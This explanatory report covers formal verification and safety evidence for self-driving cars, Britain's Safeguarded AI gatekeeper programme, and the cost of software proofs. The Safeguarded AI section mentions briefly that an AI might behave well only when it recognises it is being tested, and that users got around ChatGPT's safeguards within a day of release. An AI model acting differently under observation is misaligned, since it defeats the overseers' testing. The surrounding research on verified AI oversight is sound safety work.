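1. For every other road user, the software calculates all the places that person or vehicle could legally reach. To save time it uses simplified models that can move more freely than real cars and people, so the real movements are always among those it considers.
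2. The car's ordinary planner, which may be a neural network, proposes a path.
3. The software finds the last point on that path from which the car could still escape. From there it plans an emergency manoeuvre that avoids all the places from step 1 and ends somewhere safe, such as at a standstill.
4. If it finds such a manoeuvre, the car may follow the path up to that point. If not, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre from the previous round.

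*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) reports test drives of an earlier version at Carnegie Mellon University. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff) describes 127 experiments in a BMW. For one experiment, Pek and Althoff wrote a malicious planner that chose random speeds and swerved while heading for a foam car. The safety software stopped the BMW just in front of the foam car.

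These were fairly simple situations. To see how the software would perform in dense traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded a person driving near Munich, then ran the checks on the recording. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.6%. About half of the failures were justified, usually because the driver was too close to the car in front. The other half were false alarms, mostly because the software lacked information about who had right of way.

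The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff say that passengers wouldn't have noticed immediately. That seems optimistic, because at the drive's average speed this slowdown means braking at about 2 m/s², which the driver behind would probably have noticed too.

The software guarantees what *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. The guarantee also depends on the sensors detecting everyone and on numbers that the designers choose. In the BMW tests, they assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, but a running child is faster.

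BMW helped pay for the research, according to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, but there is no public evidence that the software went into production. It reached the second step on the five-step scale, a demonstration on a real vehicle. Researchers disagree about whether it is fast enough. Pek and Althoff report that each check takes less than 40 milliseconds and say the method works in arbitrary traffic, but *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) still describes real-time verification in complex environments as unfeasible. Work on the method continues, and *SanDRA* (2025) uses it to check driving decisions made by a language model.

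### Mobileye's rules for a blameless car

The best-known formal model of safe driving, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), came from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presented the model.

No car can be guaranteed never to be in an accident. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can't stop one of them from hitting it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is therefore designed to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It turns the legal duty of care into formulas based on five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

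The formula for the first rule starts from a bad case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, at B. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react, and during that time it may even be accelerating, at up to a. Then it brakes at a rate of at least b. If the rear car starts at speed v and the front car at speed w:

- The front car stops after w² / 2B.
- The rear car travels vρ + ½aρ² before it starts to brake, by which time its speed is v + aρ.
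- It then needs another (v + aρ)² / 2b to stop.

The minimum gap is the rear car's total distance minus the front car's:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. Comparing where the cars stop is enough, because the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

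Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car might accelerate at 3 m/s², and the front car might brake at 8 m/s². The table gives the gap for two assumptions about the rear car's brakes.

| Rear car is sure to brake at | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Front car's stopping distance | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 15.4 m | 124.0 m | 56.3 m | 83.2 m |
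| 6 m/s² | 15.4 m | 82.7 m | 56.3 m | 41.8 m |

Changing one assumption halves the gap between cars, and the proof is valid either way. If cars are five metres long, a lane can carry about 1,200 an hour with the longer gap and 2,300 with the shorter one.

The assumed braking rate also affects safety. Suppose the designers assume 6 m/s², but the brakes achieve only 4 m/s² on a wet road. If the front car then makes an emergency stop, the rear car will hit it at about 18 m/s (41 mph), even though it followed the rule perfectly. The designers could instead assume that the front car might stop instantly, but the gap would then be 139 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this would not allow a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the values.

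Loos and colleagues' condition for accelerating, published six years before RSS, is the same formula as the RSS rule for one car following another, written differently. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) produced a computer-checked proof of the RSS rule. They also turned the proved model into Python code so they could test simulated cars against it.

Pek and Althoff object that RSS relies on other drivers following common-sense rules and that it lacks a formal specification. The first objection is weaker than it sounds because their own guarantee relies on other drivers obeying the law. Strauss and Mitsch's work partly addresses the lack of a formal specification.

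The following-distance proof leaves a bigger gap in perception, because it takes the positions and speeds of other cars as given. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent systems to detect every object. If each system missed a car once in about 32,000 hours, and their errors were unrelated, both would miss one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers could then test each system separately on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. But fog might defeat two kinds of sensor at once, and the two failure rates can't be multiplied if the errors are related.

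RSS influenced IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard written by a group led by Intel, which owned Mobileye. The standard lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that an automated vehicle's safety model needs, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but doesn't set their values. Mobileye says it uses RSS in its own driving systems, Intel released a free software library for it, and the Chinese company Baidu announced in 2018 that it would add RSS to its self-driving platform. The formulas have therefore probably reached routine use, but that doesn't mean anyone has proved that the software in those products satisfies them.

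### Waymo's evidence

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). In September it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone, or about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo has therefore reached the fifth step of the scale, routine use.

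The main public evidence for the cars' safety is their crash record. Waymo has analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, whoever was at fault. In an earlier journal paper covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions.

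These are a company's figures about its own product, but outsiders can check some of them. Quartz (2026) notes that the research was peer reviewed and that federal authorities receive the crash data. It also mentions a limit, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports 45 fewer crashes, which implies about 48 for human drivers and three for Waymo. With so few crashes, chance affects the count. Waymo's true average over that distance could be as high as nine, which would still be a reduction of more than 80%.

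Crash statistics are available only after the cars are on the road, so before that Waymo relies on simulation and tests. In a post about its first million miles without a driver, Waymo (2023) mentions reconstructions of fatal crashes and studies of how well its software avoids collisions. It also uses a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Waymo Safety Methodology* lists a 2023 white paper on how the company builds one. None of this published evidence depends on a formal proof about the car, although Waymo may use formal tools internally.

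Other developers would also find such a proof hard to produce. *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* (Burgio, Ferrando and Villani, 2024) points out that a car's components often come from competing companies that don't reveal how their products work. It also cites uncertain perception and a shortage of verification experts, which the aircraft programmes faced too. RATP had an easier task with its driverless metro, where one supplier wrote the whole safety-critical program.

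### Can statistics rule out rare failures?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think that developers can't show a self-driving car is safe through test driving alone. They put the human rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of driving, and believe society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, which means one per billion hours. Testing for that rate would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

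To be 95% confident that its cars have no more than one fatal accident per billion hours on average, a company would need to drive them for about three billion hours, or 90 billion miles, without one. Driving 30 billion miles would not be enough, because a car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours has a 37% chance of getting through any particular billion hours without one. In mid-2026 Waymo was driving a little over 4 million miles a week, so 90 billion miles would take it about 400 years, or more than 80 years with five times as many cars.

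Mobileye argues that simulation doesn't solve the problem. A simulator that accurately predicts the accident rate of one version of the software may still be wrong about the next. If the new version occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers, the simulated drivers may not react as real ones would.

One argument for relying on statistics is that showing a car is safer than a human driver takes far less driving than showing it is a thousand times safer. The higher target is a choice, and passengers already ride in self-driving cars without waiting for them to meet it. By the figures above, human drivers would have a serious-injury crash about every 4.6 million miles. Waymo drives 16 million miles in four weeks. If a new version of its software were only as safe as a human driver, the chance of no serious-injury crash over that distance would be about 3%. Waymo can therefore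 compare each major release with human drivers within a month or two, but it has to carry passengers while it collects the data.

Crash records also reflect factors that a proof leaves out, such as worn brakes, misread signs and running pedestrians. For example, a theorem about following distance doesn't cover errors in which the car's vision system misclassifies a lorry as sky.

A good average safety record doesn't rule out a rare disaster. Thousands of cars running the same software share the same faults, so a bad update could cause many crashes in a day, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, criticises Tesla's monthly updates for a similar reason. Standards for critical systems require makers to show that a product is trustworthy before they sell it, and don't allow changes afterwards. Aircraft makers stockpile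 enough of the original microprocessors to last 50 years. Yet Sifakis accepts that nobody can guarantee at design time that a system as complex as a self-driving car has no flaws.

A single unusual crash can also end a robotaxi service. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in 2024. Crash statistics would have given little warning of this failure. A proof about following distances would not have helped either, because the fault lay in what the car did after the collision.

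Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers on the roads they use, but much weaker evidence about events that might happen once in a billion miles.

### What the rules require

None of the main rules for automated driving requires a formal proof. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case. It lists the topics the safety case must cover but lets developers choose their methods, so they can use a formal proof as evidence but don't have to.

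In the United States, federal law doesn't require anyone to approve an automated driving system before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights but not how well a computer drives. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes and can order recalls. States decide whether driverless cars may operate, and in California a robotaxi company needs permits from the motor vehicle department and the utilities commission.

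Countries that apply the United Nations' vehicle regulations do require approval in advance. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety evidence and tests the car on a track and on the road. At 60 km/h, the regulation requires a gap of at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. With the assumptions used above, the RSS formula gives 33 metres for the weaker brakes and 19 for the stronger, so the UN rule in effect assumes braking strength between the two. The UN has also been working on a broader regulation for automated driving, built around a safety case and audits of the manufacturer.

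Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue safety principles intended to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to allow small pilot services of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

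## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and its change of course

Britain's rules for self-driving cars don't require a formal proof, but since 2024 a public agency has funded research into proofs about much more capable AI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which supports ambitious research that might not happen otherwise, has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's original aim was to demonstrate a gatekeeper, a system that would let an AI's decisions through only if they came with a mathematical guarantee of safety. ARIA has since cancelled two large pieces of work meant to build and test one, and the programme now prioritises verification tools and secure software.

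### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the design behind the programme. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and his 16 co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a very capable AI. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

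Their alternative has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that an output meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI itself can remain a black box, as in the Simplex design. A monitor that keeps a car from hitting an obstacle needs only a model of distances and brakes, but Dalrymple and colleagues also want guarantees for household robots and medical advice, which need models of homes and human bodies.

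"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the options for the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide. The weakest world models are implicit in an AI's training data, and some of the strongest are proved to agree with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want. Only the top three of the 11 verifier levels count as strong, and all ordinary testing falls below them. Engineers can mix levels, for example by modelling sensors precisely and people only roughly.

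### One decision on a power grid

ARIA often gives balancing a power grid as an example. Suppose an island needs up to 1,000 megawatts (MW) over the next hour and plans to run six gas units of 200 MW each. An AI looks for a cheaper plan, and the gatekeeper determines whether the operator may use it.

In the world model, each gas unit has a 1% chance of failing during the hour, independently of the others. A wind farm will supply between 100 and 300 MW. A battery can add 100 MW and has a 0.5% chance of failing. The model gives no probabilities for the wind, so the verifier has to assume the worst value in the range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way, because nobody can predict it precisely.

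The specification is that a blackout must be no more likely than under the existing plan. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, gives a limit relative to doing nothing as an example of what a specification might contain.

With six gas units, the island can lose one and still have 1,000 MW. The chance of losing two or more is

1 − 0.99⁶ − 6 × 0.01 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.0015

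The AI first proposes replacing one gas unit with the wind farm. The gatekeeper rejects this plan because, if the wind is weak, the failure of a single gas unit would cause a blackout. The AI then adds the battery.

| Plan | Power in the worst wind | What causes a blackout | Upper limit on its probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six gas units | 1,200 MW | Two gas failures | 0.15% | Existing plan |
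| Five gas units and wind | 1,100 MW | One gas failure | 4.9% | Refused |
| Five gas units, wind and battery | 1,200 MW | Two gas failures, or one and the battery | 0.12% | Approved |

These limits are only as reliable as the model. If there were also a one-in-1,000 chance of a fault in the gas supply stopping every unit at once, the approved plan's risk would be about 0.22%, nearly twice the calculated limit. The decision would still be right, because the same fault would raise the existing plan's risk to about 0.25%. Comparing plans is therefore safer than relying on an absolute figure, but it doesn't help with dangers that only the new plan brings, such as a storm that shuts down the whole wind farm.

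Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for errors in the model. Suppose a controller provably never causes a blackout in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps. The chance of no blackout in reality is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model is wrong for one hour in 10,000, the formula guarantees only a 42% chance of getting through a year (8,760 hours) safely. To guarantee 99%, the model could be wrong for only about one hour in a million. Most errors would be harmless, so the real chance would probably be much higher, but the operator couldn't prove it.

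A real grid has far too many states to list in a table, and its controller may be a neural network that acts every second. Ammann hopes to use certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller reduces the grid's deviation from its target frequency by at least a tenth each second. If a checker confirms this over one second for every starting deviation in the allowed range, then the deviation will keep shrinking for as long as the grid runs. On a real grid, the quantity that shrinks would be much more complicated. An AI could search for it, and a small trusted program would check the answer. Ammann also envisages a run-time monitor and a backup controller.

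### Dickson's critique and the replies

Andrew Dickson accepts that formal verification works for software, but argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that it won't soon provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats, because those involve people, living cells and whole societies.

One example is a guarantee that a piece of DNA is harmless. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict what a new virus would do to someone is to simulate the entire body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data, and researchers at Google collected 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a brain.

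Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the general objection. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model gives a weaker guarantee rather than a false one. They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

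That last argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI with a harmful plan only needs to predict that the plan will work, whereas a gatekeeper has to rule out every harmful side effect. The AI's own model may also be inside a neural network that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret, so they suggest allowing for a range of behaviour.

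A commenter on Dickson's post objected that Dickson uses the DNA example to argue against a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. They propose synthesis machines that provably can't produce certain pathogens, which wouldn't require simulating anyone's body. The objection is fair, but Dickson also quotes a more ambitious passage from them about limiting the risk of harmful uses for any sequence. The proposal to block only certain pathogens is much more plausible.

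Harm is also hard to define. Dickson points out that even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues largely agree, and say that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Engineers could substitute something easier to measure, but an AI may satisfy the measure and still do damage. If the island's specification counted only blackouts longer than five minutes, for instance, the gatekeeper would approve a plan that caused a four-minute blackout every day.

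Proponents mainly reply, correctly, that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, though those approaches don't usually promise a guarantee. A better reply is that the behaviour of a whole system may be easier to specify than that of its parts. For example, engineers can specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict.

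Dickson's other main objection is that a proof about a design doesn't guarantee what a physical machine will do. NASA's engineers used formal tools to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but not the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

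A buyer would also need to know that the machine they are buying matches the one in the proof, down to its circuits. Dickson thinks a user has no way to check this for a chatbot on a remote server. Dalrymple and colleagues propose building systems up from simple hardware with its own proofs, including sensors that erase their secret keys if someone tampers with them. Ammann now lists the problem among the programme's open challenges, because a regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in question.

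Some criticism came from people who like formal methods. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports these methods as one approach among several but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

### The awards that ARIA cancelled

Safeguarded AI originally had three parts: tools for writing and checking models and proofs, machine learning, and applications. In June 2025, ARIA invited bids for a single £18 million award covering the machine-learning part (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*, 2025). The winner would have adapted frontier AI to work with the tools in a secure facility.

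ARIA thought the results could have global significance and cause harm if managed badly. It therefore wanted a British non-profit with strong governance and security to host the work, and asked for at least £3.6 million in commitments from other funders. Companies and universities could set one up but couldn't host the work themselves. ARIA (2025) had already offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to prepare their bids.

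Nobody received the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple explains that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than expected, so general-purpose AI would soon have many of the abilities the award was meant to develop. Dalrymple had come to think ARIA would probably pick no winner, and its chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately.

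ARIA (2024) had planned to spend £5.4 million on a first phase of applications work with ten teams and £8.4 million on a second, which was meant to produce systems for cyber-physical uses such as energy networks. ARIA cancelled the second phase in 2026 and moved its main focus to cybersecurity, as its *Safeguarded AI* explains. The agency had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than an open chat service. It now says that rapid progress has disproved its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper offers much less protection if people can get the same AI without one.

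Dalrymple also moved to an advisory role in 2026. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, became director. ARIA's chief executive is now Kathleen Fisher, who managed HACMS at DARPA.

Ammann's thesis gives two reasons for the change of course. The first is that AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools. The second is that countries had become less likely to agree in time to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

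Neither reason was that the method had failed. ARIA rejected a hypothesis about who would have access to powerful AI, not one about whether anyone can model a power grid well enough. The tools were also unfinished. Under the 2025 plan, a full definition of their mathematical language was due only in September 2026, and the working software about a year later. Technical problems in the application projects may also have influenced the decision, but ARIA has reported none. There is no public record of a test in which a gatekeeper controlled a real system, so the programme has neither confirmed nor refuted Dickson's objections.

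In the first phase, the application teams had the more modest task of finding out what customers needed and writing simplified specifications that the rest of the programme could use as benchmarks, according to the funding notice reproduced in Stotles' *Safeguarded AI*.

The best-documented team, SAILS, is led by the start-up HASH and works on pharmaceutical supply chains. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses for the technology. The team is working with industrial partners, but ARIA mentions no verified system in service. On the five-step scale, the published work is still a laboratory result. ARIA let all the first-phase projects run to their planned end and considered extending a few.

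### Verified software first

In May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million for security software with machine-checked proofs. It cites HACMS as evidence that the approach can work, and expects AI to write proofs that would otherwise take too long. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that software suits this approach because an attacker who can only send data over a network has a limited set of ways in, which engineers could in principle describe completely.

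Dickson's objections are weakest here, because the world model can leave out human bodies and societies. One suggested project shows how small it can be. WireGuard is a program that creates encrypted connections between devices. Organisations that use it also need a control system that tells each device which others it may connect to. The project would verify this control system:

- The world model describes the devices and the attacker, who might interfere with messages or take over one legitimate device.
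- The specification is that only authorised devices can find and reach the computers that the access policy allows them to.
- The proof has to show that this remains true whenever someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission.

The proof has the same structure as the train-door proof in the first section. It would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that whoever issues identities gives them to the right people.

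The call's narrower target excludes phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks of information. ARIA estimates that purely software-based attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect software would not prevent most of the damage. ARIA also acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that the description of the attacker may omit real routes of attack.

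ARIA therefore plans to pay a Red Team £2–3 million to attack the work of three to six Blue Teams, which would receive about £2.5–3.5 million each. The teams work in eight-week cycles. A Blue Team builds and verifies something for six weeks, the Red Team attacks it for a week, and the Blue Team spends the last week studying the results and choosing a new target. HACMS gave its attackers six weeks with the quadcopter, while this Red Team has only one week to attack several systems. But it can study each system while the Blue Team is building it, and it can attack again in the next cycle.

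The call also puts more weight on adoption than many research programmes do. ARIA judges bids partly on their route to real use and offers to introduce teams to operators of critical infrastructure. If a team takes no steps towards deployment within a year of finishing, ARIA can give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the software. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs in any case.

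ARIA planned to start the first projects on 1 September 2026. According to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA will announce the winners in the coming months, and there seems to be no public record yet of which systems it will fund. The call remains open to further Blue Teams, with a cut-off of 31 October 2026 for a later batch of bids, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

### What is due by the end of 2027

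The end date hasn't changed, but the programme now has different things to deliver.

| Part of the programme | Due under the 2025 plan | Due under the 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A mathematical language by September 2026 and working software by September 2027 | A broader open-source toolkit |
| Machine learning | Two years of research by a non-profit | Nothing, because ARIA cancelled this part |
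| Applications | Finished products or real pilot projects in two to four areas | Verified security software that the Red Team has attacked, by the end of November 2027 |

The toolkit is the more ambitious half. ARIA wants a common language in which people and AI systems can describe software, physical motion, chance and neural networks, and combine those descriptions. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of theory projects had 22 entries in August 2026, 15 of them still active. Together, the projects are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the language. Other teams are building a database that would accept a claim only with a valid proof, and ways for people to inspect the specifications the proofs depend on.

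Ammann still lists power grids and other physical systems as later targets, and ARIA may hold another call for applications in 2027. ARIA also has to find a maintainer for the toolkit when the programme ends. Under the 2025 plan, the non-profit that won the £18 million award would have taken over the code.

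## How proof effort and specification limited the programmes

ARIA chose security software because engineers can specify it, and hopes AI will supply the proofs. Specifying software and proving that it meets the specification each take effort, as do two later tasks: repairing the proof when the code changes, and showing that its assumptions hold in the field. Each earlier programme faced a different mix of these four tasks.

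### What eight proofs cost

Fisher and colleagues collected sizes and development times for eight verified systems, and separated the code from the proof for four of them. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* gives the split for a fifth, the CompCert compiler. Of CompCert's 42,000 lines, 14% are the compiler itself, 10% define the languages it works with, and 76% are proof.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Person-years | Person-years per 1,000 lines of code |
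|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13 | 1.3 |
| CompCert compiler | 5,900 | 31,900 | 5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| FSCQ file system | 24,000 with proof | – | – | under 5 | – |
| certiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| SHA-256 and HMAC cryptography | 407 | 14,400 | 35 | not reported | – |
| RockSalt sandbox checker | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | under 2 | under 20 |
| Nucleus garbage collector | 6,000 with proof | – | – | 0.75 | – |
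| Quark web browser | 5,500 with proof | – | – | 0.5 | – |

RockSalt has twice as much proof per line of code as seL4, which Fisher and colleagues call an outlier. RockSalt checks that untrusted code in a browser can't escape its sandbox. Much of its proof presumably describes how the processor interprets instructions, and that part would be about as long for a checker of 200 lines. A programme manager therefore can't estimate the cost of a proof by counting lines of code.

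seL4 and CompCert are easier to compare because both are of production quality. Per line of code, seL4 took about two and a half times as much work. The real difference is probably larger, because Leroy wrote CompCert in the proof assistant's own language, where a line tends to do more than a line of C.

### Why the compiler was cheaper

Fisher and colleagues suggest that the compiler was cheaper partly because its correctness is easy to state. Leroy's specification fits on one line:

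compile(S) = C ∧ S ⇓ B ∧ B ∉ Wrong ⇒ C ⇓ B

S is the source program and C is the compiled program. S ⇓ B means that running S produces behaviour B, which covers whether the program finishes and everything it reads and writes. Wrong is the set of behaviours that contain an error, such as reading past the end of an array. So if the source program runs without errors, the compiled program behaves the same way.

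The formula is short because it relies on about 4,200 lines that define what programs in each language do. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert, told ETAPS, a European group of software conferences, that defining C realistically was a first challenge. But C already had a published standard, while the designers of a new kernel have to decide for themselves what each function should do.

A compiler also splits easily into parts. CompCert has 14 passes, and each one took between 1,500 and 3,000 lines to specify and prove. Suppose a program prints 3 × 4. One pass replaces the multiplication with 12, and a later pass turns "print 12" into machine instructions. If each pass preserves the program's behaviour, so do the two together, and neither proof has to mention the other pass. seL4's functions depend on each other too much to split the proof this way.

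For one especially difficult step, Leroy proved the correctness of a checker instead of the program that performs the step. A processor has only a few registers, the fast storage it calculates with, so a compiler must decide which variables can share one. A good arrangement is hard to find but easy to check, because the checker only has to confirm that no two variables needed at the same time share a register. For example, if a program needs a and b together, and b and c together, but never a and c, then a and c can share one register while b has another. An unproved program produces the arrangement, the proved checker looks for clashes, and compilation stops if it finds any.

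### Writing the specification

For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people who prove programs correct and analysed 29 of the interviews. Eleven of the 29 said verification works only, or best, when the requirements are well defined. For some, the bottleneck was the specification rather than the proof. Five found it hard to choose how much to specify, because a specification has to be strong enough to be useful but weak enough to prove.

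These numbers count only the people who raised a subject, so they don't measure how many in the group held a given view. The group is also likely to be friendlier to verification than most engineers, since 17 of the 30 help develop tools they use.

Specification was hardest for TaxiNet, because nobody could define what counts as a real picture of a runway. The same difficulty limits proofs about self-driving cars and the broader ambitions of Safeguarded AI, where someone would have to define harm. Météor mostly avoided this problem because the rules for keeping trains apart are few and old. NASA's DAIDALUS group reduced it by helping to write the definition of "well clear" that its algorithms had to satisfy. HACMS avoided the hardest part by proving that intruders couldn't take control of the aircraft, without specifying how good the aircraft's own decisions had to be.

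Autonomy makes specifications longer. Leahy and colleagues point out that engineers have usually dealt with legal and ethical duties during design, outside the verification process. If the machine makes the decisions, those duties become requirements on its software. For example, a healthcare robot that detects that a patient needs help also has to choose how to explain this, how far to encourage the patient to take part, and whom else to involve. Engineers know much less about specifying these choices than about specifying the detection.

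### Finding the proof

Twelve of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees named the proof as one of the hardest parts of the work, and 19 said verification takes a lot of expertise. Such expertise has long been scarce. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that fewer than 5,000 people in the world were experts in formal methods.

Automatic tools save work but give engineers less control over the proof. Many of them pass the proof to a solver, which may fail without a useful explanation. Nine interviewees described automatic verifiers as black boxes. Giving the solver more facts can make matters worse, because it then has more combinations to try. One interviewee complained that an overloaded solver can't even prove that one plus one equals two. Engineers respond by hiding facts from the solver or splitting the proof by hand, which again takes expertise. Even so, ten interviewees wanted more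 automation or found the lack of it a problem.

Proof effort held back seL4 and the verification of neural networks. Reluplex ran out of time on some ACAS Xu networks of only 300 units, and the Stanford group could complete its TaxiNet proof only for a much smaller network than Boeing's. Proof was easier for Matra on Météor because its tools proved most of the obligations automatically. Run-time monitors avoid most of this effort because the main controller needs no proof.

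*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) explains how the French nuclear company Framatome saves effort in a similar way. Its engineers draw a reactor's protection logic as a diagram of connected blocks, and a program turns the diagram into C. Framatome checks the C with a second, independently written program instead of proving the first one correct. For each diagram, the second program checks that the C contains exactly the same blocks and connections, and that the blocks run in a valid order. For example, an addition that feeds a multiplication must run first. CompCert then compiles the C.

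### Repairing the proof when the code changes

Proof maintenance came up in 12 of the interviews, and Brugger and colleagues know of no mature solution. Eight interviewees complained that a slight change to one definition can break proofs elsewhere. Many therefore thought verification suited code that had stopped changing. This conflicts with other advice from the interviews to start verifying early, when code changes most.

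Improvements to CompCert have the same problem, because every new optimisation needs a proof. In Leroy's tests, programs compiled with CompCert ran 12% slower than those compiled with GCC, an ordinary compiler, at its second optimisation level. By 2011, CompCert had grown to 50,000 lines and taken four person-years of work (Leroy 2011, *Verifying a compiler*).

CompCert also handled Framatome's generated code inefficiently. The code copies long lists of signals from one place to another, and CompCert copied them one at a time, whereas GCC can merge two neighbouring four-byte copies into a single eight-byte copy. To let CompCert merge copies too, Berard and colleagues had to change parts of its mathematical model of memory. They also wrote an unproved program that proposes merges, and extended a proved checker to reject wrong ones. In a test with a real reactor-control specification, the functions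 that copy input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average, and 1.9 times as fast after Framatome also sorted the variables into a matching order. Framatome still has to add the new version to its standard tools.

Little proof work had to be redone for Météor, because RATP ran version 1.0 of the software for more than two decades. Weapons programmes that must deliver new software every year and carmakers that update theirs every month can't avoid this work so easily. A Simplex design also helps, because engineers can change the main controller without redoing the proofs.

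### Showing that the assumptions hold

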